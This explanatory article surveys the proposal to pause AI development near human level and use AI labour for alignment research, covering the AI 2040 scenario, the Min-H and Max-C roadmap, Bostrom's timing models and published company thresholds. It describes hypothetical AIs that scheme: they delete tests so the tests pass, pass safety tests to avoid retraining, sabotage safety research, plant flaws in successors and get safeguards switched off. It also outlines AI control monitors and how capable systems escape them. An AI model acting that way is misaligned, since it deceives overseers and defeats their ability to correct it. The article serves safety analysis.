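# Slowing AI development at human level to use AI for alignment research

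## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

Slowing AI development at human level is a proposed strategy for reducing the risks of very advanced artificial intelligence. Developers would keep improving their AI systems until they matched top human experts at almost all intellectual work, including AI research. They would then slow down sharply or stop, and use large numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend. They would build something much smarter only after that work had succeeded.

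The most detailed version is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. It is the newer of the group's two long scenarios about the coming years, and it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. More modest versions need no treaty, since a single company some months ahead of its competitors could pause development for those months and spend them on safety.

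Every version of the proposal assumes that the AI systems at the stopping point will be capable enough to do alignment research that people could not finish alone, yet weak or trustworthy enough for people to use safely. It also assumes that someone can hold development there for a while.

### What "human level" means

Human-level AI is AI that matches top human experts at almost all cognitive work, including AI research, without being far beyond them. Such a system could take over from a leading scientist at an AI company, choosing the question, designing the experiment, writing the code, and noticing when a promising result is caused by a bug. It could also draft a patent about as well as a top patent lawyer. *AI 2040* recommends a strategy called Plan A, whose stopping point is "top-expert-dominating AI". Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about the scenario, describe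 such AI as like humans but cheaper and faster.

An AI system that is cheaper and faster than a human is already very different from one. A company that has such a system can run as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies don't need sleep. Real systems also have uneven skills. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a system that knows more facts than any human and practically every programming language but does badly at a video game it has not played before. So "human level" is a rough range, and a system within it might be far better than people at mathematics but poor at judging which research question deserves a month's work.

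Transformative AI is a looser term for AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. "Early transformative AI" means the first such systems. The term describes the AI's effects and doesn't specify how its abilities compare with a person's. The AI in the Plan A scenario would easily qualify, since Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

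Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. For example, such a system could design a drug in one week that the whole field had failed to find, and could just as easily out-argue any negotiator or break into any computer network. Most of the worry about alignment comes from the possibility that its developers might be unable to tell its good work from work it had subtly sabotaged.

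### Alignment, scheming and control

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a set of failing software tests pass. An aligned agent repairs the code, while a misaligned one might delete the tests, or repair the code only when it expects somebody to read the change. Developers cannot program the right behaviour directly, because they train these systems on data. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a company that writes down its rules, trains a model on them, and then has no way to check whether the training worked. For example, the company cannot tell from tests whether the model values honesty for its own sake, has learned that honesty is rewarded, or has learned to be honest only about things the examiners can verify.

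Alignment gets harder as AI systems get smarter. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the standard reason: existing methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, rely on human supervision, and people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

Scheming is an especially dangerous form of misalignment, in which an AI hides its own aims and behaves well only so that it can pursue them later. For example, a model might recognise a safety test, pass it to avoid being retrained, and wait to act until it has access to the company's servers. Other misalignment is visible, as when a model flatters its users. Scheming matters for this proposal because the AI doing the alignment research could itself be scheming.

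AI control covers measures meant to keep an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. A weaker model that the company trusts might read every command a stronger one issues, block any that involve security settings, and send unusual ones to a person. Similarly, a bank that requires two signatures on large payments is protected without knowing which clerk is a thief. A capable enough system will get around these checks. The AI Futures Project uses "Max-C" for the highest capability at which they still hold, and "Min-H" for the lowest capability at which humans could hand further AI development over to aligned systems.

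### Why the interval could be short by default

Progress would not stop at human level on its own, because a system that matches the best AI researchers can do AI research, and its developers will want it to. In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test better AI systems. This work is already partly automated. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the codebase of Anthropic, its developer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a further stage, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic adds that the industry has not reached this stage and that it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

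The usual measure of the effect is the research speed-up, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A speed-up of 1.5x means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without it. The speed-up accounts for everything that takes time, such as waiting for experiments to run, so a thousand tireless copies of a researcher do not produce a speed-up of 1,000x. It covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues put at about half of current AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, so if the two halves simply add, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the overall pace.

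The arithmetic is short. If the speed-up is *m*, then *W* weeks' worth of human-only progress take *W*/*m* weeks on the calendar. Suppose that getting from human level to superintelligence would take human researchers five years of algorithmic work (an invented number). At a constant 3x it takes 20 months. But each improvement yields better AI researchers, so *m* should rise along the way, and the calendar time becomes the sum of many small pieces of progress, each divided by the speed-up at that moment:

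*T* = ∫ d*W* / *m*(*W*)

If the speed-up starts at 3x and doubles with every year's worth of progress, the five years of progress take just under eight months: four months for the first year's worth, then two months, one month, about two weeks and about one week. Very fast progress from a loop like this, in which AI systems improve AI systems, is called an intelligence explosion.

How far the loop runs depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the cost of training a model of some fixed ability has been halving every year, and research suddenly becomes 100 times faster. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but only for perhaps five to ten halvings, because research that would have reached physical limits in five to ten years now reaches them in 18 to 37 days. Diminishing returns end the rapid progress, but not necessarily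 before superintelligence, and nobody knows where the limit lies.

In the story, the speed-up is 1.5x in early 2026 and 3x by January 2027, and during 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The forecasters say this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, which means it could take anywhere from roughly ten weeks to five years. Over five years, ordinary alignment research might keep up and a deliberate slowdown would help less, whereas in ten weeks a safety team would hardly have time to finish testing one system before its successor replaced it. These are forecasts by people who think about the question full time, not measurements, and the dates have slipped. At publication, 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), but their median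 estimates were already somewhat later.

Competition is the other reason to expect a short interval. Lead time is how long the leading developer or country could stop advancing before a rival caught up. In *AI 2027*, the fictional front-runner is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors, and about six months ahead of the best Chinese company. Theft can shrink the lead. In the scenario, China could speed up its research by nearly 50% if its spies copied the leader's model.

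The proposal's supporters apply the same arithmetic to alignment research. If human-level systems sped it up tenfold, six months spent at that level would produce five years' worth of alignment work. Whether alignment research would speed up nearly as much as the rest of AI research is among the hardest questions about the plan.

### How it differs from other proposals

People who want to stop now would freeze AI at or near its present abilities. Supporters of the human-level proposal would keep building for some years, and accept the risk, so that they have far better research assistants when development stops. The two groups disagree partly about the danger and partly about whether alignment research needs those assistants at all.

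Stopping AI development permanently is a different aim. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the *AI 2040* team thinks people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The scenario also sketches Plan S, an option between that and a permanent ban, which would try to gain more than 25 years. In the discussion beneath the announcement, one of the scenario's team called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A commenter there wanted governments to go much further, dissolving the AI companies and outlawing the training of new AI researchers. A slowdown that ends only when researchers have solved alignment would also become permanent if alignment turned out to have no solution.

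A developer could also use AI for alignment research without slowing down. It would race ahead, assign some of its AI labour to safety, and hope that safety keeps pace. Much of the plan is the same, but the time available for alignment research depends on how fast capabilities happen to advance.

Even if slowed, AI development would still be fast by ordinary standards. Rodriguez and Cox report that even a freeze at today's capabilities would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a 2026 post about an open letter on the speed of AI development, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 mph to 10,000, at least until somebody can switch the engine off.

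### Where the idea came from

The two halves of the proposal, slowing AI development and using AI for alignment research, developed separately. Slowing down had few open advocates among AI safety researchers when Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that her colleagues dismissed the idea while willingly taking on technical problems that were no easier. Her idea of slowing down included less progress overall, a shift of effort towards safer work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until people were highly confident that they were safe. She also pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, citing a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s.

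Her essay already included the idea of stopping near human level, in a list of reasons people had given her for not slowing down. The argument was that safety work is probably best done just before the dangerous system exists, so developers should get as close to it as they can and then stop. Some of the other objections she answered came from a post by Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of the two endings is a slowdown.

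OpenAI set out the plan for using AI labour in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and gave it four years. To align the first automated researcher, the team planned to use AI systems to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), released that month, Leike described the plan as training the researcher and then asking it to work out how to align superintelligence. Neither account included a slowdown in AI development.

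Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk whose wife is president of Anthropic, connected these ideas more closely the same year in what he called a playbook. He divided the task into safely developing the first very powerful, roughly human-level systems and then stopping careless developers from deploying dangerous ones. He argued that a cautious company several months ahead of everyone else could use that lead to do huge amounts of automated alignment research. He also thought the loop might at first mainly increase the number of human-level systems without making each one much smarter, which would be easier to handle.

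For the next few years the combined idea appeared mostly in forum posts and scenarios. Then, in June 2026, Anthropic argued in a post that Scientific American quoted that the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced systems, so that alignment research could keep up.

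## Why slow down near human level, and at which capability level to stop

A slowdown in AI development can last only a limited time, because competitors catch up, treaties break down and governments change. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked four plans by how much political will each requires. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. Under Plan B the US government gains one to three years, and under Plan C a leading AI company uses up its lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D a company has almost no will to slow down, and a small safety team does what it can with a limited share of the computing power.

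Because so little time is available, it matters when a developer slows down. In 2020, a month of delay would have given alignment researchers one more month with GPT-3, a language model that was little help with research and too weak to scheme. Supporters of a late slowdown think a month would be far more useful once AI systems can do much of the safety work and the systems researchers study resemble the ones they fear. They would still stop before the AIs became too capable to use safely, which leaves a range somewhere around human level.

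### An example with twelve months of delay

As an illustration, suppose a developer can delay for twelve months. If AI doesn't speed up alignment research, the delay yields 12 months' worth of it. If AI makes the research three times as fast, the delay yields 36 months' worth. At ten times as fast, it yields 120 months' worth, which would take people alone ten years.

Running the stronger systems also carries a risk. If there is a fixed chance *p* each month that the developer loses control of its AIs, the chance of at least one loss over the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². A monthly risk of 0.1% gives a yearly risk of about 1.2%, and a monthly risk of 1% gives about 11.4%.

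Now suppose the 3x systems carry the lower risk and the 10x systems the higher one. The 10x systems do a little over three times as much research at ten times the monthly risk, so each month's worth of research adds about three times as much risk (0.1% against 0.033%). They could still be the better choice, because the extra research could make the next, much smarter generation of AI safer. Suppose 36 months of research would leave a 30% chance that the next generation causes a catastrophe. With the 3x systems, the chance of getting safely through both the pause and the next generation is then 0.988 × 0.70, or about 69%. To do equally well with the 10x systems, the extra 84 months of research would have to cut that 30% to 22%. If the developer expects a bigger cut, it should keep going until it has the 10x systems.

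Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the example may overstate how much stronger systems would help, since AI may speed up alignment research less than it speeds up other AI research. The risk also wouldn't compound as steadily as the example assumes. If the AIs aren't scheming, a two-year pause is hardly more dangerous than a one-year pause. If they are, the danger depends on whether they get a good opportunity to act, which could come in the first week.

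### Studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones

Researchers also learn more from a system that is close to the one they fear. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, builds this idea into models of when to launch very advanced AI. Bostrom points out that before AGI exists, safety researchers don't know which algorithms it will use, so they have to work with precursors and general theory. Once developers have a working system, researchers can run it in a restricted environment, look for the ways it fails, adjust it directly and use its own abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall".

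He assumes that safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months after AGI becomes possible and still fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years, because researchers have already solved the easier problems, and eventually becomes very slow. Under these assumptions, he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years after AGI becomes possible. In some, it is even best to speed up the work before AGI, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

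Bostrom's recommendation of a short, late pause follows largely from the schedule he assumes. His pause also differs from a pause at human level. The windfall he describes comes from studying the same system that developers are about to launch, and he deliberately avoids drawing a line between AGI and superintelligence. Researchers who pause at human level would be studying a weaker predecessor of the system that worries them most. How much their results carry over depends on how gradually alignment gets harder.

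Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing in *AI 2040*, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AIs may become less aligned as they act more independently, get better at scheming coherently and face more situations unlike their training. He expects this change to be fairly gradual. AIs at the level of top human experts would be only partway through it, so the methods that mostly work on current systems might mostly work on them too. If those methods fail, the fallback is AI control, which means keeping the AIs in guarded data centres where other AIs and people watch what they do. Alexander thinks this can contain AIs at the level of top human experts but not a superintelligence, which is his reason for stopping at that level.

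### The alignment roadmap and its thresholds

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, turned this reasoning into an alignment roadmap for Plan C. The roadmap supplements the scenario, and they describe it as a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is in the lead, that its competitors are 1 to 12 months behind, and that its leaders would accept a slowdown of several months. Even if the company follows the roadmap, they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result, because so little time is available.

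In the preparation phase, which has already begun, AIs are too weak to threaten human survival directly and not yet useful enough to transform safety research. The phase ends at initial transformative AI, which Greenblatt and Larsen place roughly where AI triples the pace of AI research labour. Overall AI progress would speed up less than threefold.

During the mitigation and elicitation period, the AIs are capable enough to do a lot of safety work, but also capable enough that scheming becomes a serious concern. The company keeps building stronger models while it strengthens its control measures and tries to get the AIs to do their best safety research, not just work that looks good. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that the AIs might plant hidden flaws in their successors, quietly sabotage the safety research, or gain enough political influence inside the company to get the safeguards switched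 off.

The pause begins when the AIs reach Min-H (minimum handoff), the level at which they are capable enough to take over AI development. They would at least need to be able to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work. The company then stops raising its AIs' general capability and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and better at safety work. It keeps the rest of the lead so that the AIs that take over have time to proceed carefully themselves.

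At the handoff, the AIs take over virtually all the work of developing their successors, along with the main strategic decisions. After that, humans inside the project no longer need an overall strategy. The AIs have to keep each new generation aligned while competitors are still racing, either by staying ahead of them or by finding some way to stop them.

Min-H is defined by capability alone, so an AI can reach it while scheming. The company pauses there because its AIs could take over the work if it could trust them. Greenblatt and Larsen prefer this point to an earlier one because stronger AIs do more safety work per month, and because studying them teaches more about what comes next. They also seem to assume that control measures keep the danger up to Min-H fairly low compared with the danger after it. A company that pauses well below Min-H can study its AIs for as long as its lead lasts,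 but they will still not be capable enough to take over the work when the lead runs out.

How capable AI is in other respects at Min-H depends on which relevant skill it is worst at. Suppose a safe handoff requires good judgement on conceptual questions whose answers are hard to check, and AIs are comparatively bad at those questions. By the time their judgement is good enough, they might be speeding up the rest of AI research enormously and be far better than any human at breaking into computers. An AI at human level in its weakest relevant skill may therefore be too strong to control.

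Beyond Max-C (maximum controllable AI), either the AI can get around the control measures, or the burden of measures strong enough to contain it outweighs the value of its work. If Max-C is above Min-H, the company can pause between them while its safeguards still work. If Max-C is below Min-H, the company has to choose between stopping at Max-C with AIs that cannot take over the work and continuing to Min-H with AIs it may not be able to contain. Greenblatt and Larsen think that a company with only a few months' lead should probably accept some risk of failing to contain its AIs, because doing so gives it more time to make the handoff safe.

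The roadmap lists other reasons to stop earlier. A company with an unusually large lead has time to pause twice, once on the way to Min-H and again when it gets there. An early slowdown can also lose little of the lead when security is poor. If Chinese developers progress mainly by stealing American models and algorithms, they slow down whenever the American companies do. In that case, the roadmap suggests that American companies go only as fast as China would by default.

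Some circumstances favour pushing beyond Min-H without a handoff. The company might have strong reason to believe that its methods will prevent scheming at higher levels too, or its safety work might be going slowly because the AIs aren't capable enough. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that the second case will be common, because they expect the delay to come from people, who have to understand the research before they can trust it. Smarter AIs would then mostly produce results faster than anybody could check them.

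A company could also go as far as Max-C if it had given up on a handoff. It might want AIs that can help develop weapons to extend its country's lead, or help emulate human brains in software so that people could think as fast as AIs. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that brain emulation would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives, even with a huge effort. That timeline makes emulation very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

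### The case for stopping earlier

The first human-level systems may themselves be too dangerous to build. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines full AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each matching or exceeding the best humans. He would prevent it with legal and hardware-based limits on the computing power used to train or run an AI. Developers could still build what he calls tool AI, such as a very capable but narrow medical system, or a general assistant that acts only under human direction.

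Aguirre thinks a runaway in AI capability is likely once AI matches human researchers at AI research. Greenblatt and Larsen would begin their pause close to that level, which by his standards leaves little margin for safety. He also fears harms that alignment wouldn't prevent. AIs that did exactly what their owners wanted could still put most people out of work and concentrate power in a handful of companies, and a rival country might start a war to stop that. Even if a pause at human level solved alignment completely, most of these objections would remain.

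The first human-level systems are also dangerous because they could be stolen. In a reply to an Anthropic researcher's safety plan, Greenblatt argues that AI companies need security strong enough to resist a determined attack by a major state once AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive. He thinks that stage will likely arrive before broadly superhuman AI, and that a company could achieve this security, but that doing so would greatly hamper its ordinary work. If a company pauses without it, spies can copy the model and development can continue elsewhere.

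A company might also miss the moment to stop. At a research speed-up of 10x, a company that takes five weeks to notice that it has passed its stopping point will have overshot it by almost a year of progress at the normal pace. Capability tests take time to run, and debating what the results mean takes longer. An earlier stopping point leaves a margin for these delays. Greenblatt and Larsen expect worse. They guess that in practice companies will scale past both Min-H and Max-C without making a deliberate decision, and that the AIs will gain control because people can no longer keep up.

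But an early pause can make a later one harder to achieve. Bostrom worries that people would see a pause at harmless capability levels as pointless and would be less willing to accept another when it mattered. Similarly, if campaigners warn of an imminent disaster and none occurs, people will take later warnings less seriously. So if there will be political support for only one pause, its organisers have a strong reason to wait. That reason is much weaker if an early pause would establish the inspections and habits that a later one needs.

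People also disagree about whether large numbers of AIs can work on alignment. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay that criticises a safety plan from Google, raises the possibility that people need to make moral advances before they can specify how an AI ought to behave, and that unaligned AIs can't contribute to those advances. The plan works only if this is not the case, and the essay lists seven other conditions that must also hold. If each of the eight had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold would be 43%. The same arithmetic applies to any plan that needs human-level AI to be controllable, do honest work, and finish the job before the developer loses its lead.

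One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued that the theoretical alignment work he trusts most, such as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes almost no use of large computers and probably won't for decades. He thinks a month of delay is about as valuable now as it will be at human level, and that limits on computing power slow the big companies without slowing the people whose work matters. Another commenter suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. To someone who believes that, ten years with human-level AI looks short and the AIs look like unreliable help.

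Plan S, the scenario's option for gaining more than 25 years, fits these views better, but its supporters still have to explain how people would use the time. The commenter who mentioned the Greeks wanted to use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. A member of the scenario's team replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations (45 IQ points) was very unlikely within 30 years, and that smarter people might simply build superintelligence faster. The team member expected a few extra decades to help in more ordinary ways, such as better public understanding of AI or tools that let countries monitor each other without exposing their secrets.

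Greenblatt's preference lies between the short pause and Plan S. He wants AIs that can fully replace human experts and that people can justifiably trust even when they cannot check the answers. Ideally these AIs would be no smarter than top experts but would compensate with speed and knowledge. Once they exist, he wants more than three years to pass before anyone has to build substantially smarter ones to stay competitive. The whole dangerous period would last roughly five to ten years.

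During the slowdown, the AIs could do research equivalent to thousands of years of thought, since they wouldn't need human help to continue. They would also advise on how to use the time, and might recommend extending it. Greenblatt wants a slowdown this long because he thinks most of the risk comes from AI far smarter than people, and he finds it frightening to go from human level to that level in only a few years. By his estimates, a single company's lead or a US government effort would provide at most three years after this point, so a longer slowdown would require an international agreement.

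### The costs of delaying too long

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives four reasons why the best delay is closer to a decade or two than to centuries. Waiting for centuries would be the best policy if every extra year made alignment safer and had no downside.

The biggest problem is that agreements break down. He cites the two START treaties, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the two countries let them lapse. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was in force for only about two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after fifteen years, both signatories would be racing again, and they would have gained almost nothing if they had done little with the time.

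Covert projects are the next problem. A country that hid a small fraction of its chips (the AI Futures Project's working figure is 1.5%) would eventually build something dangerous with them, although the team expects this to take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also improve, and once a computer the size of those universities own can train a dangerous AI, nobody can verify an agreement without very intrusive policing.

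Finally, the longer the world waits, the more likely it is to suffer a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or political decay, while the risk from AI falls as researchers make progress. At some point, another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

Three of these four downsides come from what people might do to each other while they wait, so Alexander thinks delay becomes much less harmful once people have AIs they can trust with control over things like nuclear weapons. If such AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, he would give them that time.

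The risk of waiting too long also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom compares three cases. A single company that pauses while it has a lead can't overshoot by much, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if a broad political movement against AI brought it about, and an exemption for national security could push the most dangerous work into the military. An international ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody would be left outside it to continue, and its enforcers might need very strong powers. A ban can also become permanent without anybody choosing that, because officials might find a reason each year to wait one more year.

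### How long a pause is worth its deaths

Bostrom also counts the deaths that would occur during a delay, which most writers on AI risk leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, and aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He considers only people who are alive now. In his simplest model, they live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with aligned superintelligence, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

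Waiting makes the choice more interesting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens after *t* years, are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

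The first term counts the years lived while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the long life that would follow. The best waiting time is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or zero when the expression in brackets is 1 or less. Working through the formula for two starting risks gives these waiting times:

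| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest pauses make sense when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow and needn't last long if it is very fast. So if human-level AIs multiply the pace of alignment research, a pause should be fairly short. The case for waiting ten years or more depends on progress remaining slow even with their help.

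Under Bostrom's assumptions, whenever waiting is worthwhile at all, the best time to launch is when the risk that everyone dies has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), wherever it started. That level is about 3.4% if safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, and about 19% if it removes a tenth. Bostrom's later versions add discounting of the future, diminishing value for each extra year of life, and a better quality of life after launch. These additions change the waiting times but rarely make them very long.

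People who also care about future generations get a different answer from the same inputs. Bostrom describes an earlier model of this kind, in which humanity should keep waiting as long as another year improves its chance of a safe launch by more than the year's risk of some other catastrophe. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year (an invented figure), a launch today would be fatal with a 50% chance, and a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Under that model, humanity should then wait about 38 years instead of 9.4. The disagreement is mostly moral, and better forecasts would not settle it. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of humanity's survival but had left this for later work that "might never get done". He also warned that his results don't by themselves support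 any particular policy.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading fits what Bostrom recommends before AGI better than what he recommends after it, because Bostrom wants developers to be ready to pause once they have a finished system.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on medical progress. If it became clear that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years even without AGI, fifty years of extra safety work would add less to people's risk of death than ten years of waiting does now. A pause at human level might bring this about, because millions of expert-level AIs would be doing medical research alongside alignment research. Alexander expects cures for cancer and probably for ageing during such a pause. Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce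 deaths quickly, since new treatments must go through long clinical trials before they reach most of the world. If Alexander is right, medical progress during a pause at human level would offset much of the harm from the delay. An earlier pause would not have this benefit, or at least not as quickly.

### The hardware overhang

A pause on building more capable AI doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. According to the hardware overhang objection, developers can use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once when the pause ends, so AI may leap forward instead of advancing steadily. Bostrom includes this in his list of ways a pause can backfire and adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, the pause would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, and then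 nobody could govern it.

The size of the overhang depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability halves every year. Even without new chips, a one-year pause then has the same effect as doubling developers' computing power, and a ten-year pause has the same effect as multiplying it by about a thousand. The same improvement makes cheating easier, because after six years a developer could train the same AI with 1/64 of the original computing power. The overhang objection is therefore much weaker against a company that pauses for six months at human level than against a government that freezes AI at an early stage for a generation.

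One reply is to restrict hardware as well, as Aguirre's limits on computing power would do. A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce *AI 2040*, proposed a variant called "Plan A*" in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. It would let research on algorithms continue but slow it by severely limiting the supply of chips, which he thought would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This depends on how much algorithmic progress needs large experiments. A commenter put the share at about 90%, without giving evidence. If it is anywhere near that, a shortage of chips would slow progress in algorithms as well as in computing power. But if one clever idea could make superintelligence possible with little computing power, limits on chips would only postpone the problem.

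In *AI 2040*, governments mainly hold back algorithms rather than chips. They let the number of chips grow inside data centres that the United States and China can both inspect. Human-level AIs need those chips to do alignment research, so the hardware is useful during the pause. The drawback, as a commenter pointed out, is that a breakthrough in algorithms would matter much more with so many chips available. Another commenter wanted to forbid researchers from sharing such breakthroughs, but the scenario's team objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another problem raised in the same exchange was that if American and Chinese officials both knew of a very efficient algorithm, each country could use it secretly.

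Developers can also avoid a sudden leap by never freezing completely. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, the US and China set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, so society encounters each level before the next one arrives. They then hold the ceiling near top human level for years, while their chips could support much more capable AI than either country allows. If the agreement collapsed, only limits on what each side could do with its chips would be left to prevent a very fast race.

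## What would trigger the slowdown

Anyone who plans to stop near human level needs a way to tell when AI has reached that level. The usual design is a conditional commitment, in which a company chooses a measure, sets a threshold, and promises in advance what it will do when its models cross that threshold. For example, a company might measure how much AI speeds up its research, set the threshold at 2x, and promise not to train more capable models until outside experts have accepted its safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

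The promise to slow down comes early because the decision gets harder later. A company that has just trained the best model in the world will have customers waiting for it, rivals a few months behind, and staff with plausible reasons why the test result doesn't count. If the company has already published the threshold and what it will do on reaching it, everyone can see if it breaks the promise.

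No company has a test for human-level AI in general. Companies instead track how much AI contributes to AI research, because that skill could make the period when AI is at human level very short.

### The published thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company will conclude that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Automated research must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and progress must seem likely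 to speed up even more if the trend continues. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.

Doubling progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple their computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which is equivalent to having nine times the computing power. At double that rate of progress, a year's gains would be equivalent to having 81 times the computing power. Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for chips to finish their experiments, so their company may fall well short of an 81-fold gain.

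Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to safeguards. It plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It also wants its staff to be better than its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached that goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry, including a strong argument that neither a leading state nor a company's own CEO could cause a catastrophe by stealing the models, but it does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

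OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can use it to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

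The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the higher level when it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind then calls for tighter security and a safety case that covers both large-scale internal use and public release. Of the three companies' promises, OpenAI's comes closest to a pause, but its threshold is also the furthest from being reached.

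### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a commitment to stop, under which it would not train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included this commitment, but version 3.0 removed it.

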